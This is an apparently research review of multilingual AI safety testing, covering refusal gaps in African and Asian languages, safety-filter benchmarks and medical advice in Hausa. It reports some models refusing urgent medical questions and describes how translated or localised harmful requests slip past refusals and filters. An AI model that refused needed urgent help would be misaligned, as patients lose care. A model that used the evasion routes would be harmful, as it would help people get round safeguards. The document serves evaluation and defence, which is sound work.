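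In 2023, GPT-4 failed to refuse 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, which have little digital text, and less than 15% of those in languages with more, according to the studies that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed.

### Refusing, helping and missing the point

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, sent Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 harmful requests in English and 14 matching ones in each of four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about 2 million speakers. Fourteen requests are too few to rank the four languages, since the true rate for Igala could be from about 16% to 61%. Faruna defines the loss of refusals as *1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English)*, which gives 61% for Igala. The published figure of 55% is instead the English rate minus the Igala rate.

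The design probably exaggerates the gap. The English requests were plain, while the others included local cultural context, so the two versions differed in more than language. The software that counted refusals also looked for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could record a refusal in Yoruba as compliance.

A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still fail to help with it. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) sent six models 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers of each language rated whether each answer was harmful and, separately, whether the model had understood the request. The highest refusal rate in English was 69%, but in Yoruba some models refused none of the requests. Most of them understood little Yoruba. The raters judged that Aya 101, which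 was trained on 101 languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests. GPT-4o mini was more dangerous in Yoruba, where harmful requests succeeded 23 percentage points more often than in English.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 543 harmful requests in English and in each of several African languages. GPT-4.1 sorted the answers into refusals, harmful answers and off-target answers, which miss the point of the request. Three native speakers per language then labelled a sample of answers from five of the models.

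| | Refused | Harmful | Off-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's labels, English | 78.1% | 15.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1's labels, six African languages | 62.7% | 17.2% | 20.1% |
| Native speakers' labels, Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% |
| Native speakers' labels, Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% |
| Native speakers' labels, Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% |

In GPT-4.1's labels, the refusal rate was 15 points lower in the African languages than in English, but the rate of harmful answers was only 1.4 points higher. Off-target answers made up the rest of the difference. An evaluator would therefore conclude that the guardrail had largely failed if they counted only refusals, but that it had held if they counted only harmful answers. A low rate of harmful answers can be misleading. In the native speakers' labels, Amharic had fewer harmful answers than Swahili, but the models refused only 15% of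 the Amharic requests.

A model's failure to understand harmful requests is unreliable protection, because a better model may understand them. On one set of Amharic requests, off-target answers fell from 50% with Grok-3 to 27% with the newer Grok-4.3, but harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%. Misunderstanding also affects people with ordinary questions. In the published results for eight models, about 13% of harmless requests in English got off-target answers, compared with 28% in the African languages.

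The judge, GPT-4.1, is another source of error. It gave the same label as the native speakers for 80% of the Swahili answers but only 57% of the Amharic ones. Its harmful rates could well be too low. Native speakers called 26% of GPT-5.2's answers harmful, while GPT-4.1 called 9% harmful over the full set of requests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the native speakers saw only 50 requests per language, which may have been harder than average.

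### Newer models and cheaper ones

The 2023 result no longer holds for the best models. In Akinode and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 refused 18% of harmful requests in the African languages, GPT-4o refused 61%, and GPT-5.2 refused 83%. The gap between English and the African languages shrank from 39 percentage points to 8. Claude Opus 4.8 refused about 80% of harmful requests in both English and the African languages.

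This progress does not extend to every model the same companies sell. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model from the company that makes Opus, gave harmful answers to 14% of requests in English and 33% in the African languages. On standard requests from an English benchmark, the rate was 2% in English and 58% in Yoruba.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in ten African languages. A judge model scored each model from 0 to 100 on how safely it handled a mixture of harmful and harmless requests.

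| | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 |

The bottom three are open models, which anyone can download and run. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is related to the top scorer, which may have inflated that model's score, but this could hardly explain a gap of more than 40 points for Llama. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) also tested this Llama model, using machine-translated requests. It found no harmful answers in English but some in each of the five other languages, including Swahili and Yoruba.

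Azime and colleagues describe many of the poor answers as "incidental non-assistance", meaning the model failed to help because its reply was garbled or incomplete. Even GPT-5.6 Luna scored 86 for language quality in the African languages, compared with 99 in English. If a test counted any unhelpful reply as safe, a model would get a higher safety score for writing badly.

Small models are cheap, and some can run without an internet connection, so services in poor places may be especially likely to use them. More training in the right languages can help. Azime and colleagues also tested a 4B version of Qwen3.5 adapted to African languages. It scored 15 points higher than the ordinary version in those languages, reaching 51, but 8 points lower in English. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, reach a similar conclusion about sycophancy, or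 agreeing with whatever the user says, after testing six open models in 38 languages. One model, Sarvam-M, agreed no more often in the low-resource languages its developers had targeted than in widely used ones, but its rate was 36 points higher in languages outside its training. Shah and colleagues therefore give more weight to which languages the training covers than to model size.

### Translated requests and local ones

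Most multilingual tests translate requests written for an English benchmark. Akinode and colleagues did this with 100 standard requests, but they also adapted the same 100 to African settings by adding local places and institutions. They ran the adapted requests in both English and African languages, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the language from that of the content. The table shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over nine models.

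| | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard requests | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| Requests adapted to African settings | 17.0% | 20.5% |

Changing the language of the standard requests raised the rate by more than 9 points, while adapting their content to local settings in English raised it by 11. Once the content was local, changing the language added only about 3 more points. A company could therefore have found much of the problem by asking someone who knows Lagos or Kampala to write its English test. However, the adapted requests were often more detailed than the originals, which may explain some of the increase.

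The researchers also used 343 requests that people in Nigeria had written from scratch, and got similar results. But they had removed requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused, so the set was deliberately hard and shouldn't be used to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

### When English is the less safe language

Some models refuse harmful requests more reliably in other languages than in English. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested three models on 60 harmful requests they wrote about crimes and abuses familiar in West Africa. Each request had four wordings in English and four in Hausa, for a total of 1,440 evaluations. Native speakers drafted the Hausa versions.

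| | Safe answers in English | Safe answers in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.4% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.1% | 44.6% |

Each percentage is based on 240 answers. GPT-5.1's drop is too large to be chance, but Claude's 7.5-point gain could be, since its interval runs from about −1 to 16 points. Said and Sani suggest that Claude became more cautious when it was unsure what a Hausa request meant. They did not test this, and an answer could be labeled "safe" whether the model was being cautious or was confused.

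The study's scoring also has weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers and agreed with human experts on 87% of a sample of 270. In a smaller sample, it rated a related model, Gemini 3 Pro, more leniently than GPT-4o did, marking 26% of its answers safe compared with GPT-4o's 18%. The study also reports that 18 of GPT-5.1's answers went from safe in English to unsafe in Hausa, but its percentages imply at least 35.

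In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that the reversal is real. They sent 315 harmful requests in ten languages to 16 models from five companies. They ran most models at several randomness settings, giving 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each request ten times in each language, producing 1.9 million answers, which GPT-5.2 judged. Swahili was the only sub-Saharan African language tested.

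The researchers analysed the answers with item response theory, which comes from school testing. If many pupils take the same exam, their answers can reveal both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. Here the models are the pupils, and a safe refusal is the right answer. The probability of a safe answer is:

*P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])*

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols separate the possible causes of a failure:

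| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language than in English |
| β | How hard the request is to refuse in English |
| γ | How much harder the language makes every request |
| τ | The extra difficulty of this particular request in this language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

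Suppose α is 2.7, θ is 0.9, and δ and β are 0. In English, γ and τ are 0 by definition, so the probability of a safe answer is σ(2.7 × 0.9), or 92%. If every request is slightly harder to answer safely in Swahili, with γ = 0.2, the probability falls to σ(2.7 × 0.7), or 87%. If this request also has its own gap in Swahili, with τ = 0.46, the probability falls to σ(2.7 × 0.24), or 66%. The values of α, θ and τ are typical of the study, and the others are invented.

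A weaker model with θ = 0.24 would also give a safe answer 66% of the time, but in English and with no language gap. The two cases have the same failure rate, so telling them apart requires comparing results across many models and requests. If most models fail on one request in Swahili but do well on the others, the researchers attribute the failures to τ. If one model does badly on everything, they lower their estimate of its θ. To separate the two explanations, they used 40 requests that seemed about equally hard in every language as a common scale, and assumed that most values of τ are close to zero.

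Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of Claude's five. Many configurations are the same model under different settings, so a fairer count is six of the 16 models. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often followed the expected pattern, with their worst results in Swahili or Javanese. Akinode and colleagues also found that Grok did worse in English, using different requests and a different judge. In their tests, Grok-4 gave harmful answers to 23% of requests in English and 9% in the African languages, where it also refused more often.

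Misunderstanding explains little of this reversal, since Zhang and colleagues found it in only 2.2% of Grok's answers. Akinode and colleagues found a far higher rate of off-target answers in their tests, possibly because Igbo and Amharic have much less digital text than most of the ten languages in Zhang and colleagues' study.

Some requests were harder than in English even after allowing for the language's general effect. These request-specific gaps (τ) were most common in the languages with the least text, affecting about 34% of requests in Swahili and 44% in Javanese, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were often for requests about theft and weapons. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although native speakers found six severe mistranslations among the most extreme cases, including one that turned a request about stealing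 a car into one about warming it up.

The researchers also tested whether their equation could predict results that weren't used to fit it. When they left out a whole language, the equation ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time. This ranking is useful, but it can be accurate simply because some requests are hard in every language, and it doesn't give the failure rate in the new language. For a new family of models, the equation did slightly worse than looking up how other models had handled the same request in the same language. The opposite patterns in Grok and GPT suggest why developers can't assume that a gap in one company's models will appear in another's.

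### Looking for the refusal inside the model

Oppong and colleagues looked for the cause of failed refusals in the internal states of small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Their dataset, LoDNA, has harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, both as literal translations and in versions that native speakers adapted to local culture. As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful English requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. They call the result, *r*, the English refusal direction. The same subtraction in Hausa gives a Hausa direction, and the share of the English one that it retains is:

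*retained share = (r_Hausa · r_English) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%*

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. In an example with two-number lists, if the English direction is (10, 0) and the Hausa direction is (1, 8), the retained share is 10/100, or 10%. Yet the Hausa direction is almost as long as the English one, so the model clearly separates harmful Hausa requests from harmless ones, but in a different direction.

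The retained share was below 10% in 11 of the study's 12 tabulated combinations of model and language. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%, and native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused relatively well in Swahili. A share below 10% means that the difference between harmful and harmless requests in that language hardly resembled the one in English, not that the model lost 90% of its refusals. For literal translations, the share was negative in half of the combinations.

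That match is suggestive but only correlational, because the researchers measured the internal states without changing them. They could test for causation by strengthening the English direction while a model reads a harmful Hausa request and checking whether it then refuses. The direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, not refused requests with answered ones, so it may partly reflect what the requests are about. The models also split Amharic words into many small fragments, which could distort their internal states before refusal is involved. The study has no well-covered language such as French for comparison, so it is unclear whether a share below 10% is unusual. Oppong and colleagues say that models of this size offer no suitable comparison language.

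The written answers provide more direct evidence that misunderstanding isn't the whole problem. In one case, Mistral evidently understood a harmful request, since it complied in fluent, grammatical Swahili.

### Joint tests by national institutes

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a joint testing exercise in ten languages by AI safety institutes and similar government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They wanted to develop a common method and compare AI judges with human ones, and treated the models' results as secondary.

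The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, with more than 6,000 translated prompts. An AI model scored the answers and people checked them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that results in Kiswahili (Swahili) differed by up to 31 percentage points between the two models. Sometimes a model gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions, which a judge looking only for refusal wording could easily miss. Both models are older than most of those in Akinode and colleagues' tests, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current models.

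Kenya's institute labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but it did not choose the models or define the measures. Singapore ran the tests on its own platform, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no record that Kenya could repeat the evaluation. If a Kenyan bank adopts a different model next year, the institute has a method to follow but no documented access to that platform.

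A companion exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), tested whether models would commit fraud or leak sensitive information while using software tools to carry out tasks, some of them in Kiswahili. A model that refuses to explain how to commit fraud might still take part in one when the request looks like routine office work, so a high refusal rate in conversation doesn't show that the model will also refuse when carrying out tasks.

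## Safety filters and lists of harms tested in Singapore and Africa

A bank or clinic that doesn't want to rely on a model's own refusals can add a safety filter, a separate model that checks the user's message before it reaches the main model, the answer before it reaches the user, or both. In a new setting, the filter may misread the language, or it may process the language correctly but miss a harm that its developers never listed.

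### How a filter reaches a decision

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Singapore's government technology agency built for public services. The team began with a list of six kinds of harm: hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct. They gathered about 26,000 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums, and had three language models label each one against the list. To check a new text, the filter uses a model from OpenAI to convert it into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. A small program trained on the labelled examples then turns those numbers into scores between 0 and 1, including one for how likely the text is to be unsafe. If that score passes a threshold, here 0.5, the filter flags the text.

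A missed harm is a harmful text that the filter lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless text that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces missed harms but causes more false alarms. Researchers often combine the two errors in the F1 score:

*F1 = 2 × harms caught / (2 × harms caught + false alarms + missed harms)*

An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the test messages were harmful. If 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and a filter catches 80 of them but also flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones, its F1 score is 160/225, or 71%. With the same error rates, the filter would score 88% if 766 of the messages were harmful. A filter that flagged every message would score 18% on the first set and 87% on the second.

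A threshold that works on average can also fail in a particular language. Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, trained a classifier to sort news by topic in 16 African languages and pass uncertain articles to a person. They chose a single threshold for all the languages so that the classifier would mislabel at most 10% of articles. It met the target overall, but about a fifth of its automatic labels in Somali were wrong. A separate threshold for Somali fixed this without retraining, but it sent 43% of Somali articles to a person instead of under 10%. Safety filters use thresholds in the same way, though the size of the problem may differ because they detect harms rather than topics.

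### Thirteen filters in four of Singapore's languages

RabakBench, named after a local word for "extreme", comes from the same agency as LionGuard 2. To build it, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, started with 1,341 texts in Singlish, a form of English mixed with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. Some were forum comments, and others were comments rewritten as requests to a chatbot. About a fifth came from an automated attack, in which one language model wrote texts to fool existing filters and another suggested improvements. A person removed any of these that made no sense or didn't fit local usage. A language model then translated the set into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, for a total of 5,364 examples.

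Three language models voted on the labels. The paper's abstract gives agreement of 0.70 to 0.80 out of 1, but the detailed results give 0.68 to 0.72 between each model and the consensus of six Singlish speakers. The table shows F1 scores for four of the 13 filters.

| | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0% | 82.5% | 84.3% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7% | 86.6% | 81.6% | 76.7% |
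| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 60.5% | 54.2% | 65.9% | 73.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9% | 68.8% | 39.0% | 2.3% |

WildGuard averaged 86% on standard English tests and 47% here. Those averages come from different texts, some of which had been made deliberately hard for the attack. The comparison between the four languages is fairer because the texts and labels are the same. WildGuard's 2.3% in Tamil means it caught only 1% or 2% of the harmful texts.

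However, reviewers rated the Tamil translations only 2.5 out of 5 on average, compared with about 4 for Chinese and Malay, so the translations may have lost some of the harmful meaning. Qwen3Guard and LlamaGuard 4 scored higher in Tamil than in Singlish, which suggests that the translations kept much of it. But the filters may also have flagged more texts in Tamil, whether safe or unsafe. In RabakBench, 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, as in the second example above, so flagging every text would score 87%, slightly above the best result in the table. Without separate rates for false alarms and missed harms, we can't tell which explanation is right.

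Even local labels can be doubtful. Chua and colleagues argue that filters mistake local exaggeration for danger. Their example is "jump down MRT track", which Singaporeans commonly say to express frustration (the MRT is the city's metro). But their instructions to the labelling models list almost the same phrase as an example of suicidal thoughts, so a filter that correctly treated it as a complaint could be marked wrong.

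Local examples seem to help a great deal. Tan and colleagues found that their design averaged 80% when trained only on Singaporean comments and 45% when trained only on public English datasets. The finished filter scored 88% on RabakBench's Singlish texts but only 67% on the Tamil ones. The Singlish score is probably inflated, because the same three models labelled both the filter's training examples and the benchmark.

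*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) helps separate the effect of language from that of content. It scored 20 filters out of 100 on a measure that covers every possible threshold. On average, scores for prompts were 5 to 6 points lower in Southeast Asian languages than in English. Scores were about 36 points lower for culturally sensitive prompts than for the others, both in English and in the other languages. The second comparison is less certain because the prompts differ, but the filters clearly had trouble with something other than vocabulary. The modest drop between languages also suggests that a badly placed threshold may have caused part of the loss on RabakBench, which tested filters at 0.5, the default most practitioners use.

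### Local rules in ten African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether filters could apply rules designed for African settings. It started with questions that 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts from six African countries had written for an earlier Google-led project. One question was about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how a chatbot should respond in that country. Other models then wrote two conversations, one in which the chatbot followed the rules and one in which it broke at least one.

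The researchers used Google Translate to put the rules and conversations into African languages. In the paper, "full localization" means that both are in an African language, not that local people wrote them. Native speakers of four languages each checked 20 translations, and the researchers used their judgements to set a cut-off for an automatic quality score. The researchers dropped Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, because it scored close to zero, which left ten languages. The table gives F1 scores for six of the 15 models.

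| | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4% | 83.1% | 80.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2% | 44.5% | 37.6% |
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9% | 1.8% | 1.4% |

DeepSeek is a general language model, and the two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard are filters that apply whatever rules they are given. All three did very well in English, so they could handle the African content once someone had written the relevant rule. The other three filters rely on fixed lists of harms. Llama Guard and NeMoGuard did badly even in English, so a language barrier can't explain their results. A chatbot that gives a young Nigerian smoker false reassurance may break a local rule without matching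 any category on their lists. CultureGuard also uses a fixed list but scored 87%, so filters with fixed lists don't always do this badly.

Scores drop from the first column to the others because of the language, since the content stays the same. With everything translated, error rates ranged from 24% in Swahili to 44% in Nyanja. Bigger models were not always safer, since the 120B version of gpt-oss-safeguard lost 43 points and the 20B version lost only 19. About half of the conversations break a rule by design, so a filter that flagged every conversation would score about 67%, as CultureGuard did in the last column. Some of the drop may be due to bad translations rather than bad filters. Because language models wrote both the rules and the violations, real conversations could be harder to judge in any language.

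### Harms that nobody put on the list

A filter can't be trained to catch a harm that its developers haven't thought of, and a test based on their list of harms won't reveal the omission. Madhava Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, develops this point in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*. Several studies have found that automated attacks expose more weaknesses in language models than human testers do, and at lower cost. Gaikwad argues that these studies measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a fixed list of harms, not what the list leaves out. They therefore don't show that human testers are becoming unnecessary, as some people conclude.

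People who write a list of harms include the ones they know about, which today are mostly harms in English and under American or British law and institutions. A test built from the list rarely uncovers other harms. Automation doesn't help, because a program that searches the list more thoroughly can't detect a missing entry. Identifying one usually takes someone who knows a place where the harm occurs.

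Gaikwad supports this with two cases from older fields in which the tests were sound for what they covered. Cryptographers spent years checking the mathematics of security systems, but a 1993 survey of cash machine fraud traced almost all of it to faulty installation, poor procedures and similar mistakes. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people, and a 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

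The first step has some independent support. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks and found that they often relied on translated English prompts and made little use of local categories of harm.

Developers can learn about missing harms after release and add them. Gaikwad accepts that this helps, but argues that it depends on who can report an incident and in what language. Databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so a woman in rural Bihar who loses money after following a chatbot's advice in Maithili is unlikely to appear in one.

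In Gaikwad's small experiment, Llama 3.1 8B received 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark, in English and five other languages. It gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other languages (9.3%) were unsafe. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 800 tries. That calculation treats the 375 prompts as independent, but they are the same 75 requests in five languages, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests.

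The measurements are also shaky. A translation model produced the prompts, and a small filter, Llama Guard 3 1B, judged the answers, but no native speaker checked its judgments. The 24% rate for one group of Yoruba prompts rests on only six answers. Abdullahi and colleagues found that a larger version of the same filter performed poorly in African languages, so the filter may have made many errors in either direction. Gaikwad suggests treating the figures as a lower bound because machine translation strips out local slang and references. That is possible, but the figures could also be too high if the filter flagged answers too garbled to help anyone.

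A more basic limitation is that every request came from HarmBench's own list. The experiment shows that a model can handle listed harms worse in other languages, which is another example of misread language. It can't show that the list omits any harm, so the main argument rests on the historical cases and reasoning.

To Gaikwad's credit, the paper names three results that would count against it:

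- An automated attacker limited to an English-centred list finds local harms as often as people from the places concerned.
- The harms that English tests miss turn out to be spread randomly across languages and legal systems.
- Incident reporting shows no bias in language or access, and developers absorb harms in other languages as fast as those in English.

The experiment provides only indirect evidence about the second of these and none about the others. Testing the first would be the most informative. Researchers could have an automated attacker and a group of testers in Kano test the same model during the same week, then have local judges count the distinct harms each found.

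### More languages for the same list

Engineers have made progress with languages that safety filters misread. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) built a filter for 100 languages by training it on only 13. They started with a model already trained on text in all 100, sorted the languages into eight groups by how similarly the model represented them, and trained the filter on one or two widely used languages from each group. In 11 low-resource languages outside the training set, the larger version's F1 score averaged between 83% and 86%, compared with 86% in English. In another test, a filter trained on Hindi scored 86.1% in Sindhi, about the same as one trained on Sindhi (85.6%).

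This is good evidence that a filter can recognize a known harm in a language it was not trained to filter. But the tests in those 11 languages were machine translations of English benchmarks. CREST scored 82% on one of two collections of culturally specific material and 57% on the other. Bansal and Mishra also report only F1 scores, which don't show the balance between missed harms and false alarms.

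*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, gives both rates. The developers wrote a list with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, they generated harmful requests and harmless ones with similar wording, such as a question about how investigators detect arson. They then translated many of these pairs so that the filter would not learn to treat an unfamiliar script as a sign of danger. The table shows the smaller version's results on multilingual tests.

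| | Missed harms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 22.1% |
| European languages and Hebrew group | 1.0% | 16.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 8.7% | 62.7% |
| Indic | 5.8% | 68.5% |

If 10 of 1,000 messages to an Indian health service were harmful, this filter would catch about nine of them but also flag about 678 of the 990 harmless ones. It would still score highly on a test made up entirely of harmful requests. The false-alarm rate also depends on the test, even within one language. In English, it was 22.1% here but 4.3% on the report's seven most prominent benchmarks.

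The report's rows for Indic and Southeast Asian languages almost certainly describe one language each, because its overall averages match a 17-language test set in which Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. That set includes no African languages. The developers trained HaloGuard on seven African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Amharic, but give no results for any of them. When they tried an automatic check of the training data on 30 Amharic translations of harmful requests, it rejected 29 accurate ones, so they turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

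Even the rate of missed harms depends on who defines harm. HaloGuard's developers reviewed a large sample of its errors in English and decided that 77% of the apparent missed harms were mistakes in the benchmarks, which cut the rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some corrections are hard to dispute, such as relabeling a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" as safe. The developers also considered a question in Spanish about how to "stalk" photos on Facebook safe because looking at public photos is legal, but a women's shelter might consider it harmful.

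Better language coverage has limited value if the list of harms is incomplete. Suppose a list includes 80% of the harmful requests made in a town, and a filter catches 95% of those and none of the others. The filter catches 76% overall, but a test based on the same list would give a figure of 95%. Catching 99% of the listed requests would raise the true figure to 79%, while adding half of the missing harms to the list would raise it to about 86%.

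A long list of harms like HaloGuard's probably has fewer gaps than a short one, but nobody can count the gaps by testing against it. Filters that take rules as input, like those in UbuntuGuard, make a gap easier to close because an operator can add a rule without retraining anything, but somebody still has to know about the harm and write the rule. Even Singapore's carefully localized list has no category for bad professional advice or breaches of privacy. Chua and colleagues therefore left warnings about both out of their comparison, so a filter would have got no credit for catching dangerous medical advice in Singlish.

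## Medical and financial advice for people unlike the testers

Refusals and safety filters are meant to stop harmful requests and harmful text. They don't help when the model answers an ordinary question wrongly, or gives advice that suits most people but is unsafe for the person asking. If a mother asks how to treat her child's malaria, the model has no reason to refuse. If it recommends chloroquine, which Nigerian guidelines prohibit for the most dangerous form of the disease, a filter will probably let the answer through because it looks like normal medical advice. At Penda's clinics, a clinical officer could check AI Consult's advice before it affected the patient, but this mother has nobody to check what she reads. Many people are in her position. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

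### Clinical questions in Hausa

In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues tested medical questions in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. They wrote 12 questions in English, four each on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, and matching ones in Hausa. For each disease, one question asked about treatment, one described an emergency, one invited a dangerous mistake, and one asked whether a traditional remedy was enough. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether he can stop treatment. The full course takes six months, and stopping early can make the bacteria resistant to one of the main drugs.

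Five of the six models were small enough to run offline on an ordinary computer, and two of these had extra medical training. The sixth was a frontier model, one of the most capable available, which the researchers used online through Google's Gemini service. Two fluent Hausa speakers independently scored all 128 answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partial or vague one, 0 for a wrong, missing or unintelligible one, and −1 for an actively harmful one.

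| | Mean score in English | Mean score in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five local models | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| Frontier model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The frontier model gave no harmful answers in either language. Oladimeji and colleagues describe the local models as harmful on average in Hausa, but the average score of −0.03 is practically zero, and the second rater's scores averaged +0.18.

The local models failed in different ways. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B often gave harmful advice, and Llama answered many of the Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language. MedGemma 4B, one of the medical models, timed out on most of the Hausa questions. Gemma 2 9B held up best, though its score fell from 1.83 to 0.67, and it usually failed by refusing to answer. A refusal test would never count those refusals as failures, even when the question describes a child too ill to drink.

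One of the two raters considered a useless reply to an emergency harmful, while the other usually didn't. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.70 out of 1 for correctness but only 0.22 for harm. At first, 38% of the local models' Hausa answers were rated harmful, compared with 5% in English. After seeing the disagreement, the researchers wrote a rule that failing to give urgent advice in an emergency is harmful but garbled text in other cases is not, which reduced the Hausa figure to 25%. Neither rater had clinical training.

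### What 128 answers can separate

A low score in Hausa could mean that the medical questions were too hard, that no model can handle them in Hausa, or that these particular models can't. The local models' English scores show that they knew much of the medicine, and the frontier model's Hausa score shows that a model can understand and answer the questions in Hausa. Oladimeji and colleagues conclude that the problem is the class of model and not the language. Blaming the combination of model class and language would be more accurate, since the same small models did well in English.

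The table makes the evidence from the frontier model look much stronger than it is. Five local models answered 24 questions each, which accounts for 120 of the 128 answers and leaves eight from the frontier model. The researchers say they excluded several of its answers because of service errors, and the published averages for each disease add up only if the remaining eight are all about tuberculosis, four in each language. The score of 1.75 therefore comes from four answers. Even if none of four answers is harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as about 50%. The study also provides no evidence of how a frontier model handles malaria or sickle cell disease in Hausa, and the local models did worst on sickle cell disease.

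The gap remains in a fairer comparison limited to the tuberculosis questions, where the published averages imply that the local models scored 1.60 in English and 0.05 in Hausa. The frontier model's four good answers show that these questions can be answered well in Hausa, which is what the argument requires, but they are little evidence of how reliable that model is.

The evidence that the local models did worse in Hausa is stronger, since all five models' scores fell. However, their 60 Hausa answers all come from the same 12 questions. One question used a Yoruba word for a herbal remedy, which confused the models, but leaving that question out would raise the Hausa average to 0.05 at most.

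The study doesn't show why small models have this problem. They have fewer parameters than frontier models, may have been trained on less Hausa, and ran in a compressed form that stores their parameters less precisely. A faster computer might also have prevented some of the timeouts. Running the same model with and without compression would isolate the effect of compression. Training text probably matters, since more training in African languages helped Azime and colleagues' 4B model without making it larger.

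### When the translation is wrong

A service could avoid a model's weak Hausa by translating the question into English and the answer back, but translation has its own errors. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives examples from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "You have been given intravenous insecticides". It also turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. The panel took these examples from research by Nigatu and colleagues and does not say how often such errors occur.

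Testing the model in English would miss all of these errors because the text was correct before translation. The more plausible mistake could do more damage, since a patient would probably question a drip of insecticide but might well believe that she has diabetes.

### The same answer for different people

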